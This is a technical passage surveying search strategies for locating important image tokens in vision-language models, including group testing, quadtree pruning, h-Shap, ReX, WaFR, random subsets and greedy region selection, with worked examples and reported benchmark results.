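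Whether to use the sign of an effect depends on the question. Keeping only regions with negative effects under noising finds those that support the clean answer, and it takes fewer tests. But it discards regions that support the alternative, such as block D, along with any evidence for the clean answer inside them. If one part of D has an effect of −0.5 and the rest has +1.2, a signed rule discards both. Using the absolute size of the effect keeps D, so the search can separate its parts. The signed rule is hard to justify unless compute is very limited or the researcher expects almost all effects to have the same sign.

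### The assumption behind pruning

Pruning assumes that a region without an effect contains no part with one. For a threshold $t$, the assumption is

$$|E(S)| \le t \;\Rightarrow\; |E(T)| \le t \quad \text{for every } T \subset S$$

Teneggi and colleagues start from much the same premise, that if an area of an image is uninformative, so are the smaller areas inside it. They justify it for classifiers that give a positive label whenever any part of the image contains the thing they detect, such as an infected cell in a blood smear. The same reasoning suits a question like "Is there a dog?" but not "Is the cup to the left of the plate?", because answering the second requires evidence from both places.

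The idea of testing in groups goes back to medical screening. In the 1940s, the United States Army had to screen large numbers of recruits for syphilis, which few of them had. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive result means at least one person in it is infected (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019, *Group Testing*). Dorfman's procedure then tests everyone in a positive pool separately.

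If $k$ of $n$ people are infected, the best pool size for this procedure is $\sqrt{n/k}$, and the total is at most about $2\sqrt{nk}$ tests. For three important tokens among 4,096, that would mean groups of 37 tokens and some 222 tests. Repeated splitting does better. Aldridge and colleagues describe a method that first divides the items into $k$ groups and then halves the positive ones, using

$$k \log_2 \frac{n}{k} + O(k)$$

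tests, where $O(k)$ stands for an extra cost that grows no faster than $k$. No method can guarantee the right answer with fewer than $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ tests, because each yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of possible answers. For three tokens among 4,096, the minimum is 34. A quadtree search takes at most 64 tests to find them, not counting the clean run, so a cleverer choice of groups could save only about 30 passes. Improving the pruning rule is probably a better use of effort.

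Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that if at least 36.9% of the items are positive, no group testing method that guarantees the right answer can beat testing each item separately. On a 64 by 64 grid, that threshold is 1,512 tokens. Quadtree search can become slower than a sweep with as few as 685 important tokens, or 17% of the grid, if they are scattered as unfavourably as possible.

These results assume that the tests work perfectly. Aldridge and colleagues note that, in practice, a lot of uninfected blood could dilute a positive sample until the test no longer detects it. Something similar can happen in a large image region. If 255 background tokens each have a random effect of around 0.01 logits, their effects will typically add up to about 0.16 in either direction, which is enough to hide a token with an effect of 0.1.

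Unlike samples in a pooled blood test, tokens patched together can also cancel each other out, because one token can support an answer while its neighbour opposes it. Simulation researchers face the same difficulty. Bettonvil and Kleijnen (1997) introduced sequential bifurcation to find the few important inputs in a simulation that may have, for example, 300 inputs. The method changes a group of inputs at once, then either dismisses the group or splits it in two and tests the halves.

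Sequential bifurcation rules out cancellation by assuming that the researcher knows the direction of each input's effect. In a model of a factory, for instance, it may be clear that adding a machine can't reduce output and that more frequent breakdowns can't increase it. The researcher can then change every input in the direction that raises output. If the effects are additive and none is negative, the group effect is at least as large as any effect inside it:

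$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} E(i) \ge E(j) \quad \text{for every } j \in S$$

A group below the threshold therefore can't contain an input above it, which is exactly the guarantee that pruning needs.

Shi, Kleijnen and Liu, in *Factor screening for simulation with multiple responses*, list known signs as one of three conditions under which the method works best. Another is that a fairly simple formula, with no interactions among more than two inputs, approximates the simulation well. The third is that two inputs without important effects of their own have no important interaction. Woods and Lewis discuss a closely related assumption and cite evidence from industrial experiments that it may not hold.

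When the conditions hold, the method can save many runs. Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson applied it to simulations of a supply chain for an Ericsson factory in Sweden, including a model with 92 inputs. They tested 21 combinations of inputs five times each to allow for random variation, and these 105 runs produced a shortlist of 11 inputs. Changing the 92 inputs one at a time, with a baseline and the same number of repetitions, would take 465 runs.

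A researcher can't tell from a photograph whether overwriting a given image token will raise or lower the logit difference. Opposing effects are less likely to cancel out with a narrow counterfactual, because most of the changed tokens should push the answer the same way. If the two images differ only in the colour of a banana, replacing any part of the yellow banana with blue will probably favour "blue". Ablation gives less reason to expect a common direction, because it removes evidence for both answers.

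A researcher could use gradients to estimate the sign of each token's effect, then search the positive and negative groups separately. The groups would no longer be solid squares, and tokens given the wrong sign would bring back some cancellation. But the estimates take so little compute that even rough signs might be useful.

### Blocks and Hierarchical in language models

Kramár and colleagues tested two grouping methods with activation patching on text-only Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They aimed to find the units with the largest effects in as few forward passes as possible. Each unit was a single neuron or part of an attention head at one position in the text.

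Their Blocks method closely resembles Dorfman's procedure. It assigns units to blocks of equal size, patches each block, ranks the blocks by the size of their effects, and tests every unit in the highest-ranked block before moving to the next. Large blocks take a long time to test from the inside, while small ones take many passes just to rank. Kramár and colleagues tried blocks of 2, 6, 20, 60 and 250 units. For 4,096 image tokens, three of which matter and fall into different blocks, the same sizes would lead to these costs:

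| Block size | Tests of blocks | Tests inside three blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 6 | 2,054 |
| 6 | 683 | 18 | 701 |
| 20 | 205 | 60 | 265 |
| 60 | 69 | 180 | 249 |
| 250 | 17 | 750 | 767 |

The middle sizes require similar amounts of computation, so a researcher who doesn't know how many tokens matter can choose either without losing much. The figures assume that the three blocks rank first. If another block ranks above them by chance, the method also tests all of that block's tokens.

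The Hierarchical method groups small blocks into larger ones, so it doesn't have to rank all the small blocks before it starts looking inside them. It keeps a queue of untested blocks, ordered by the measured effect of the larger block each came from. A part can't rank higher than any of the larger blocks that contain it. The method repeatedly tests the block at the front of the queue and adds its parts to the queue, until the budget runs out.

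Hierarchical has no threshold, so it never permanently discards a block. It searches blocks with small effects later, and given enough passes it will reach every unit. This is safer than pruning, and it would be easy to adopt for image regions by replacing the threshold in the quadtree search with a queue. It doesn't remove the assumption, however. If an important token is in a block whose effects cancel, the search will probably run out of passes before reaching it.

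Kramár and colleagues split each block into three. If only one of $N$ units has an effect, splitting into $B$ parts takes $\log_B N$ rounds of $B$ tests each, a total of

$$B \log_B N = \frac{B}{\ln B} \ln N$$

This is smallest when $B$ is about 2.72, and the nearest whole number is three. But for 4,096 units, the formula gives about 23 tests for thirds and 24 for either halves or quarters. On a square grid of tokens, the convenience of splitting into quarters easily outweighs saving about one test.

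These experiments grouped units into blocks at random, which would be a poor choice for image tokens. If 64 of an image's 4,096 tokens are important and form a square that matches one spatial block, testing the tokens in that block finds them all. If the 4,096 tokens are instead shuffled into 64 random blocks, about 41 of the blocks will contain at least one important token, and testing every token in those blocks would take about 2,600 passes. Results for random blocks in language models may therefore underestimate how well spatial blocks would work on images whose important tokens are close together.

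Both methods needed fewer passes than testing units one by one in random order, but gradient estimates clearly beat them. Kramár and colleagues counted the passes needed to rank the units and then confirm the most important ones by ordinary patching. They had tuned the block size and number of levels in the grouping methods for the best results, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap. Gradient estimates cover all units at once, which is a large advantage when a model has millions of them.

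That advantage may be smaller for image tokens. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and replacing a token's entire activation changes far more than replacing one neuron. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to be less accurate for larger components and suggest ordinary patching for those. If patching every token at every layer is too slow, they recommend Blocks for a single pair of inputs, mainly because its results are easy to interpret. For many pairs, they prefer patching random subsets, since the compute needed for Blocks and Hierarchical grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

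A researcher with one pair of images can use both gradients and a search. The gradient estimates take about as much compute as testing a few regions, and patching the 20 highest-ranked tokens would add 20 passes. Adding a quadtree search with $k = 3$ would keep the total below 100 passes. If the search finds a region with a strong effect that contains none of the high-ranked tokens, the gradients have probably missed something. If a high-ranked token has a clear effect but lies in a region that the search discarded, the pruning rule has failed, and the region should go back into the search.

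## Hierarchical attribution methods tested on images

Every method in this section explains an image classifier by masking pixels. None of the experiments patches activations or uses a vision-language model, but they are still the most detailed tests of coarse-to-fine search, because many use images where the position of the evidence for the label is known.

The three main methods are h-Shap, ReX and Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR). To use them for activation patching, a researcher would replace the activations of a region's tokens with those from a counterfactual run instead of covering the region's pixels. The smallest region would be one token, and the researcher would measure the logit difference rather than the label's score.

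Each test would keep its direction if adapted to patching. h-Shap and ReX hide most of the image and check whether the visible part still produces the label, as in denoising. WaFR hides one region and leaves the rest of the image visible, as in noising.

The conditions that make each search reliable are harder to transfer to image tokens. Unlike pixels, tokens mix information from different parts of the image, so a condition that holds for a photograph may fail for its tokens.

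### h-Shap

h-Shap, the method of Teneggi and colleagues, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are image regions and the payoff is the classifier's output. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the region becomes visible, taken over every combination of other regions that may already be visible. The number of combinations doubles with each extra region. For an image of only 10 by 10 pixels, an exact calculation would take tens of trillions of years, even at a billion runs a second.

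h-Shap keeps the calculation small by allowing only four players. It divides the image into quadrants and runs the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quadrants. The value of quadrant $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq Q \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(3-|C|)!}{4!}\,\big[f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\big]$$

where $Q$ is the set of four quadrants and $f(C)$ is the output when only the quadrants in $C$ are visible. The weight is 1/4 when $C$ is empty or contains all three other quadrants, and 1/12 otherwise.

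Suppose the classifier outputs 1 if it detects a cross and 0 if it doesn't, and each of the two top quadrants contains a cross. The top left quadrant changes the output only when the top right one is hidden, which is true of four combinations, whose weights add up to 1/4 + 3/12 = 1/2. Each top quadrant therefore has a value of 1/2, and each bottom quadrant has a value of 0. Masking one quadrant at a time would have given the top quadrants a value of 0 too, because the classifier would still detect the other cross.

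h-Shap splits each quadrant with a positive value into four and repeats the calculation, hiding everything outside the region it is splitting. This works if an image is positive if and only if some part of it is:

$$f(C) = 1 \iff C \text{ contains at least one important unit}$$

A unit is the smallest region the search tests. A single important unit must be enough to produce the label, and nothing elsewhere in the image can suppress it.

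Under this condition, a quadrant with a value of zero can't contain anything important. Revealing a region may change the output from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so no term in the sum is negative. The sum can be zero only if every term is zero, including the one that compares the quadrant alone with a blank image. The classifier therefore outputs 0 for the quadrant alone, which means the quadrant contains no important unit. The proof fails for a classifier whose score can fall when more of the image is revealed, because positive and negative terms can then cancel.

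If the label needs both a cup at the top left and a plate at the top right, the first round still gives each of those two quadrants a value of 1/2. In the next round, h-Shap searches the cup's quadrant with the plate hidden. The output is 0 for all 16 combinations, so the search stops.

If $k$ of $n$ units are important, h-Shap needs at most

$$16\,k \log_4 n$$

passes. For three important tokens on a 64 by 64 grid, this is 288, compared with at most 65 for a quadtree search that splits three regions per round and patches each part once. The worst case is also much more expensive. Splitting every region down to single tokens would take 21,840 passes, more than five times as many as a full sweep.

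The final map gives the same value to every unit identified as important. This is correct under the condition, because these units are interchangeable. But it makes the map less useful for patching experiments, which usually aim to show how much each region matters.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on finding crosses among other shapes, malaria parasites in blood smears, and green traffic lights in street scenes. It located the targets more accurately than other methods based on Shapley values and was 10 to 100 times faster. It did equally well on images with one cross and images with six. All three tasks ask whether at least one target is present, so they suit the condition unusually well.

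Very small regions caused problems even in these tasks. When the search continued down to squares of 5 by 5 pixels, the map of a blood smear failed because the classifier couldn't recognise such a small fragment of a cell. Tokens may be less affected, since each one carries some context from the surrounding object. However, they probably still have the problem, because Izadi and colleagues found that single tokens gave the worst maps when they patched activations in classifiers.

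A cut through the target can create the same kind of fragment. In synthetic scenes 2,048 pixels wide, Danese and colleagues moved a target from a position aligned with the region borders to one centred where four regions meet. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each method ranked the target's pixels above those around it. h-Shap fell from 0.885 to 0.522, while WaFR stayed at 0.995 or above in both positions. This is probably because h-Shap shows the classifier a quarter of the target on a blank background, whereas WaFR removes a quarter from an otherwise complete scene.

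### Owen values in PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT

PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT use Owen values, which extend Shapley values to players (here, image regions) that belong to groups. A region's Owen value covers every combination of regions within its own group, but each of the other groups is either entirely visible or entirely hidden. If an image has 16 blocks in four groups of four, the Shapley value of one block depends on 65,536 combinations, while its Owen value depends on 128, because there are eight combinations of the other three groups and, for each of these, 16 combinations within the block's own group.

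Owen values preserve some of the context that h-Shap removes. When the label depends on both the cup and the plate, the method tests parts of the cup in some combinations where the plate is visible, so those parts can still receive credit. But Owen values take longer to compute. According to Teneggi and colleagues, PartitionSHAP's runtime on a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of regions, while the number of passes in h-Shap grows only with its logarithm. For 4,096 tokens, the square is about 16.8 million, so in practice the user has to limit the number of passes, which leaves some regions unsplit.

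PartitionSHAP can halve rectangles along their longer side, while ShapBPT uses the colour-based tree of Rashid and colleagues. Danese and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier, using the deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the highest-ranked pixels first. PartitionSHAP did better on both tests, scoring 0.066 to ShapBPT's 0.125 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.734 to 0.714 on insertion (higher is better).

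ShapBPT did better on images made by joining four photographs, where the measure was the share of attribution that fell on the photograph showing the target class. Its share was 0.844, compared with 0.748 for PartitionSHAP. Regions that follow colour may help keep attribution inside the right photograph without ranking its pixels better. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ShapBPT, which used 1,000 passes per image while PartitionSHAP used 5,000.

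### ReX

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, which looks for a minimal set of pixels that preserves the original label when everything else is masked. It ranks regions by responsibility, which is $1/k$ if the smallest such set containing the region has $k$ regions, and 0 if no minimal set contains it.

Suppose a bison fills the left half of a photograph. The classifier recognises it when both left quadrants are visible, but not when only one is. Each left quadrant then has a responsibility of 1/2, and each right quadrant has 0. If the top left quadrant were enough on its own, it would have a responsibility of 1 and the others would have 0. The formula in the published pseudocode counts masked regions instead and doesn't reproduce both of these results, so the released code is worth checking before adapting the method.

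The search works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, which Chockler and colleagues call superpixels although they don't follow colour or texture.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible superpixels. This takes 14 passes, because the result for the full image is already known and the blank image isn't tested.
3. Calculate the responsibilities and keep the superpixels above a threshold. To save time, the default settings continue only with the smallest combination that preserves the label.
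4. Divide each remaining superpixel into four and repeat. If two superpixels are needed together, keep one visible while refining the other, then swap them.
5. Stop when a superpixel has fewer than ten pixels or all four parts have the same responsibility.
6. Start again with another random partition, 20 times by default, and average the responsibility of each pixel.

ReX then adds pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns. The fourth step solves h-Shap's problem with the cup and the plate because the plate remains visible while ReX searches the cup.

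Averaging over partitions makes the result depend less on where the cuts fall. In one photograph, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. A single partition gave only a crude map, but adding more showed separate areas of high responsibility on either side of the person. By 100 partitions, the area around the rear tyre clearly had the highest responsibility. The same averaging would take a lot of compute for image tokens. On a 64 by 64 grid, 20 partitions would take about 1,680 forward passes, roughly 40% of a full sweep, if one superpixel passed at each of six levels.

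Chockler and colleagues state that the search assumes the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible superpixels. This assumption can fail when very unimportant pixels surround important ones. They say this could happen in adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a classifier, but that they don't encounter it in practice. The assumption is reasonable for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. It is riskier for tokens, because an isolated register token could be important while the tokens around it are not.

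ReX was compared with other methods by using each method's ranking of pixels to find a set that preserves the label. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results of masking superpixels, Grad-CAM uses gradients, and RISE averages the results of many random masks. The table gives the average size of the set for ImageNet photographs, as a percentage of the image.

| Classifier | ReX | LIME | Grad-CAM | RISE |
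|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Vision transformer | 16.9 | 22.5 | 62.8 | 33.6 |

ReX found the smallest sets for all three classifiers, but the vision transformer needed 16.9% of the image, about five times as much as ResNet-50. The same could happen in vision-language models, whose encoders are usually vision transformers. On LLaVA-1.5's grid, 16.9% would be about 97 tokens, too many for a search designed to find three or four important ones. ReX also didn't have the best overall ranking for the transformer, scoring 0.69 on the insertion test compared with 0.73 for LIME.

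### Wavelet Find-and-Refine

WaFR first runs a quadtree search that masks one region at a time, then uses random masks to rank the areas the search left unsplit.

WaFR masks a region by replacing each pixel with the average colour of its square in a 16 by 16 grid. The region loses its fine detail but keeps its rough colours. On photographs of factory parts, the average search took 98 passes with this method, down from 143 when regions were painted grey, because fewer large regions had an effect merely from losing their colour. A narrow counterfactual could have a similar benefit in activation patching.

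After the search, WaFR applies 127 random masks, each hiding about half of the grid's 256 squares, and uses regression to estimate each square's contribution. The final map ranks the small regions found by the search first, then the rest of the image in the regression's order. If an image is no larger than the classifier's usual input, WaFR skips the search and uses regression alone, with 1,023 masks.

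Danese and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic scenes in which the classifier had to find one checkerboard pattern among other patterns. The scenes ranged from 256 to 8,192 pixels wide. Each doubling of the width added 4.7 passes on average, and the highest-ranked pixel lay inside the target in at least 99.5% of scenes. With about the same number of passes at 8,192 pixels, RISE's highest-ranked pixel lay inside the target in 25% of scenes.

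The industrial tests used photographs of defective products from the VisA and Real-IAD datasets. The pathology tests used lymph node images, either crops up to 8,192 pixels wide or whole slides of 1 to 5.5 billion pixels. The table gives the AUROC for ranking the marked defect or tumour above its surroundings. Sobol estimates how much of the variation in the output comes from each square of a grid.

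| Method | VisA | Real-IAD | Tumour crops | Whole slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.684 | 0.949 |
| h-Shap | 0.652 | 0.664 | 0.560 | 0.922 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.697 | 0.736 |
| RISE | 0.923 | 0.959 | 0.620 | 0.608 |
| Sobol | 0.886 | 0.917 | 0.752 | not run |

RISE, which has no hierarchy, did as well as WaFR on both industrial collections. On the tumour crops, Sobol and ShapBPT (0.739) both did better than WaFR. WaFR had the highest score only on the whole slides, where it used a median of 176 passes.

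WaFR appears far better than RISE on the industrial images when measured by the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box around the defect. In VisA, this share was 65% for WaFR and 2% for RISE. Much of the gap arises because RISE gives positive scores across the whole image, while WaFR gives them only to small regions found by the search. When Danese and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked 0.1% of pixels, the figures were 66% for WaFR and 59% for RISE.

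On whole slides, WaFR's lead over h-Shap isn't statistically significant in the main comparison, though h-Shap needed far more computation, with 27,968 passes on one slide compared with 458 for WaFR. RISE scored 0.608 with only 256 masks, but 0.784 in a separate comparison with 4,096. PartitionSHAP was limited to 500 passes per slide, a tenth of its limit on smaller images, which may also explain part of its lower score.

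Removing the search from WaFR lowered the AUROC on whole slides by only 0.009, so the search accounts for very little of the 0.949. But without it, the highest-ranked patch lay in a tumour on only 60% of the tumour slides tested, down from 100%. Removing the random masks instead lowered the AUROC more, from 0.947 to 0.906 on the same ten slides. The search therefore mainly helped to find the best evidence, while the masks helped to rank the other patches.

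### The closest test to activation patching

The whole-slide classifier encodes each 224-by-224-pixel patch separately, then a second stage combines the encodings to predict whether the slide contains a tumour. WaFR can therefore mask a patch by changing what the second stage receives, without running the encoder again. This resembles replacing image tokens at the input to a language model.

One important difference is that the encoder doesn't exchange information between patches, so each stored vector describes only its own part of the slide. Another is that masked patches usually drop out, because a filter treats them as empty background. When Danese and colleagues kept them in with replacement vectors, WaFR's AUROC changed by just 0.002. The choice mattered much more for Occlusion, which masks large squares one at a time, and partly reversed its ranking on some slides.

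They also compared WaFR with removing every patch separately on ten tumour slides, using another classifier for the second stage. The full sweep took a median of 18,299 passes and had an AUROC of 0.561, while WaFR took 200 passes and had an AUROC of 0.939. Both always ranked a tumour patch first. The sweep probably ranked most of the other tumour patches poorly because a tumour can cover many patches, and removing one leaves the others to support the same prediction. A sweep over single tokens may have the same weakness, so it isn't always the right standard for judging a group search.

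### Why the ranking changes with the data

The synthetic scenes suit a quadtree search because their evidence is small and isolated. Masking the region that contains the checkerboard removes the only evidence for a positive classification, so the search can discard all the other regions early. Methods with a fixed number of masks need larger masks as the image grows, until a single mask covers the target along with a lot of background.

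The search is slower and less reliable when the evidence is spread out. If a tumour extends across several regions, masking one of them may barely change the model's output, and more regions need splitting. On the largest tumour crops, the average number of regions split per round rose from 3.3 at the start to 27.4 at the finest level. Random masks can do better because they hide many regions at once, and some of them cover most of the tumour.

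The search also suits larger regions of evidence, provided they are compact. On slides from five other hospitals, WaFR scored 0.980 for tumours more than 2 millimetres across and 0.918 for smaller ones. Even the larger tumours may occupy a small part of a whole slide.

All these methods miss copies of the evidence when it appears in several places. In scenes with two or four copies of the checkerboard, WaFR, h-Shap, Occlusion and RISE each found only 29 to 70% of the copies. This is surprising for h-Shap, which is supposed to find every copy when its condition holds. One possible cause is that Danese and colleagues kept only regions at or above the 70th percentile in each round. If four quadrants each contain a copy and their values differ slightly, that threshold keeps just one of them.

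The pruning rule can matter as much as the hierarchy. HiPe, another hierarchical method, splits every region whose effect exceeds the midpoint between the smallest and largest effects in that round. When Danese and colleagues ran it on 20 whole slides with no limit, it used a median of 88,997 passes. Its AUROC on the ten slides with tumours was 0.870, compared with 0.947 for WaFR, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

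The choice of measure also affects the ranking of methods. AUROC rewards methods that rank the whole object well, and a method can find one important pixel without doing so. The deletion test can penalize a correct map. Chockler and colleagues show this with a photograph of a starfish in which four separate areas are each enough to produce the label. A map that correctly marks all four gets a poor deletion score because the model keeps the label until the last area is deleted.

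In the most relevant test on ordinary photographs, Danese and colleagues ran the search on 100 ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels, where WaFR would normally use regression alone. Regression did better than the search on all three tests of how well a map predicts the classifier's behaviour. But it used 1,024 passes and the search used 306, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with the same number of passes. Even so, an object often fills much of a small photograph, and 256 squares are already fine enough to locate it.

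In vision-language models, a large object on LLaVA-1.5's grid of 576 tokens resembles the ImageNet photographs, and a full sweep or random masks may be practical. A small sign in an image of 4,096 tokens is much closer to the checkerboard scenes, so a quadtree search is more useful.

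## Random subsets and greedy selection of regions

A quadtree search divides the image in one fixed way. If a token that supports the answer shares a block with one that opposes it, the search may discard both. Two other strategies avoid a fixed tree. One patches many random subsets of tokens and infers each token's effect from the results. The other, greedy selection, builds a set of regions by repeatedly adding the one that most improves a score. Researchers have tested random subsets with activation patching, but only in text-only language models, and have applied greedy selection to vision-language models only by masking pixels.

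### Estimating effects from random subsets

Kramár and colleagues call the first strategy subsampling. Each test patches a random subset in which every token has the same chance $p$ of being included, independently of the others. The estimated effect of token $i$ is the mean effect of the subsets that contain it minus the mean effect of those that don't:

$$\hat{E}(i) = \operatorname{mean}\{E(S) : i \in S\} - \operatorname{mean}\{E(S) : i \notin S\}$$

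Suppose that, under noising, token A changes the logit difference by −2.0, B by +2.0, C by −0.6 and D by nothing, and that the effects are additive. With $p = 1/2$, one balanced choice is the eight subsets with an even number of tokens:

| Subset | None | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group effect | 0 | 0 | −2.6 | −2.0 | +1.4 | +2.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

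The four subsets with A have a mean effect of −1.3, and the four without it have a mean of +0.7, so the estimate for A is −2.0. The same subtraction gives +2.0 for B, −0.6 for C and 0 for D.

A fixed block containing A and B would have no effect. Here, four of the eight subsets contain only one of the two tokens, which separates their effects. With random draws, the share of such subsets is $2p(1-p)$, which is half at $p = 1/2$ and 18% at $p = 0.1$.

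The estimate is unbiased under additivity because B, C and D are equally likely to appear in subsets with A and without it. Their contributions therefore cancel in the subtraction, exactly in this example and on average with random draws. This depends on drawing the tokens independently. If every subset contained exactly two of the four tokens, subsets with A would include only one of the others, while subsets without A would include two, and the estimate for A would be about −2.5.

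### How many subsets to test

Eight tests are more than it takes to patch four tokens one by one. Subsampling saves passes only on larger grids, where each pass provides information about every token. With $M$ subsets and additive effects, the typical error in the estimate for token $i$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \ne i} E(j)^2}$$

If three of 4,096 tokens have an effect of −1 and the rest have none, estimates from 300 subsets have a typical error of 0.1, so the three should stand out. If every token has an effect of 0.05 in one direction or the other, the error is still as large as the effects after 4,096 passes, and a full sweep would measure every effect directly in the same number of passes. Subsampling therefore works well for finding a few strong tokens, even scattered ones, but poorly for mapping weak evidence spread across the image.

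With a set of image pairs, a researcher can run each test on a randomly chosen pair, which is why Kramár and colleagues recommend subsampling for averages over many inputs. But in photographs, token 200 may cover a dog in one image and sky in the next, so averages for single positions make sense only if the images share a layout. Otherwise, the researcher can group tokens by role, such as the object, the ring around it, the background and the register tokens, and test random combinations of these groups. The same results can also provide confidence bounds on effects that another method may have missed.

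### How interactions bias the estimate

Kramár and colleagues work out the bias for a model in which only pairs of tokens interact. If $\sigma_{ij}$ is the interaction between tokens $i$ and $j$, the average estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{E}(i)\big] = E(i) + p \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma_{ij}$$

A subset that contains token $i$ also contains each other token $j$ with probability $p$, and when both are present, their interaction contributes too. Subsets without $i$ contain no interactions involving $i$, so the subtraction leaves these interactions in the estimate.

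Two tokens are redundant if either is enough for the right answer. As in the toy circuit, their single effects are 0 and their interaction is −1. Subsampling at $p = 1/2$ estimates each token's effect as −0.5. This is not the correct single effect, but it is useful because it detects tokens that a sweep over single tokens would miss. If both tokens are necessary, the single effects are −1 and the interaction is +1, so the estimates are again −0.5. Repeating the test with a different $p$ distinguishes the two cases. At $p = 0.1$, the estimates are −0.1 for the redundant tokens and −0.9 for the jointly necessary ones.

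Small interactions can add up to a large bias. If a token has an interaction of −0.001 with each of 4,095 others, the bias at $p = 1/2$ is about −2. Lowering $p$ to 0.02 shrinks the bias to −0.08, but each token then appears in only about six of 300 subsets.

Scattered subsets also leave many of an object's tokens in place, which may be why LLaVA-1.5 usually still named an object after Neo and colleagues ablated 250 random tokens. Random combinations of small blocks or superpixels would probably work better for objects, because each test would remove neighbouring tokens together. These tests could not separate opposite effects within a block, however, unless the researcher repeated them with different block borders.

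### RISE and LIME

RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) applies a similar idea to pixels. It covers random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible, without subtracting the average output when it is covered. If all pixels are equally likely to be visible, omitting the subtraction changes the scores but hardly affects their ranking. In the four-token example, using only the subsets that contain each token would give −1.3 for A, +0.7 for B, −0.6 for C and −0.3 for D. The order is correct, but D wrongly appears to have an effect. The missing subtraction also explains why RISE maps tend to give positive scores to the whole image.

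LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, masks random combinations of superpixels and fits a linear regression:

$$f(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is masked, and $w_i$ is its estimated contribution. LIME gives more weight to masked images that are closer to the original. Regression accounts for other superpixels that happen to appear more often alongside superpixel $i$, whereas this imbalance adds noise to a difference of means. If effects are exactly additive, 65 suitably varied tests are enough for 64 regions, the same number needed to run the clean image and patch each region once. A researcher could fit the same regression to subsets of patched tokens, but interactions would still distort the weights.

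### Building a set one region at a time

Greedy region search looks for a small set of regions that accounts for the output. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, apply it to the words that a vision-language model generates. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into superpixels and gives a set $S$ the score

$$F(S) = \sum_{t} \Big[\, p_t(S) + 1 - p_t(V \setminus S) \,\Big]$$

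where $V$ is the set of all regions, $t$ runs over the chosen words (strictly, pieces of words), and $p_t(S)$ is the probability of word $t$ when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The first term is high if $S$ is sufficient for the answer. The rest is high if $S$ is necessary, because the answer becomes unlikely when the regions in $S$ are masked. The search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set.
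2. Try adding each remaining region in turn, and calculate the score of the enlarged set.
3. Keep the region that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat until every region has a place in the ranking or the set is large enough.

Using both terms helps when regions interact. Suppose the right answer has a probability of either 0 or 1:

| First region tried | Probability with only this region visible | Probability with only this region masked | Score |
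|---|---|---|---|
| A cup, when the answer needs both cup and plate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of two identical signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A blank wall | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Using only the sufficiency term would miss the cup, and using only the necessity term would miss the sign. The two terms are worth recording separately because their sum can't distinguish these cases. With activation patching, denoising the region would give the sufficiency term, and noising it would give the necessity term.

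EAGLE keeps the earlier words of the answer fixed while it scores later ones, so one pass can score several words of a caption. But the earlier words may already make the later ones likely, as "banana" does for "tree" in "a cat is perched on a banana tree".

Chen and colleagues measure this reliance on the text by tracking each word's probability as they add regions in ranked order. They subtract the lowest probability from each value and sum the differences. If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and then to 0.3, the total is 0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A total near zero suggests that the word depends mainly on the text. The total can reveal a rise and fall that comparing the full image with no image would miss. Because it also grows with the number of regions, comparisons are safest between words for the same image.

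### How well greedy search works

EAGLE did better than two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, on captions for COCO photographs in every model tested. The table compares EAGLE with the better of the two on the insertion and deletion tests, and with the slower one on time.

| Model | Insertion: EAGLE | Other | Deletion: EAGLE | Other | Seconds: EAGLE | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
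| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 258 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 436 | 63 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 804 | 54 |

In these models, EAGLE needed 12 to 18 GB of graphics memory, compared with 37 to 97 GB for the gradient methods, but took about 7 to 15 times as long as the slower gradient method. Its lead on insertion was smaller for questions about images, at 0.02 to 0.07.

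These tests favour greedy search because they measure almost exactly what it optimises, which is how quickly the probability of the answer rises as regions are added in the chosen order and falls as they are removed. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring point for a word lay on the object it names. EAGLE beat another method, TAM, by 36% when they used boxes around the objects and by 43% when they used outlines. This evidence is more independent, but it still depends on the assumption that the model gets the word from the object itself.

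### The cost of greedy search and the savings from PhaseWin

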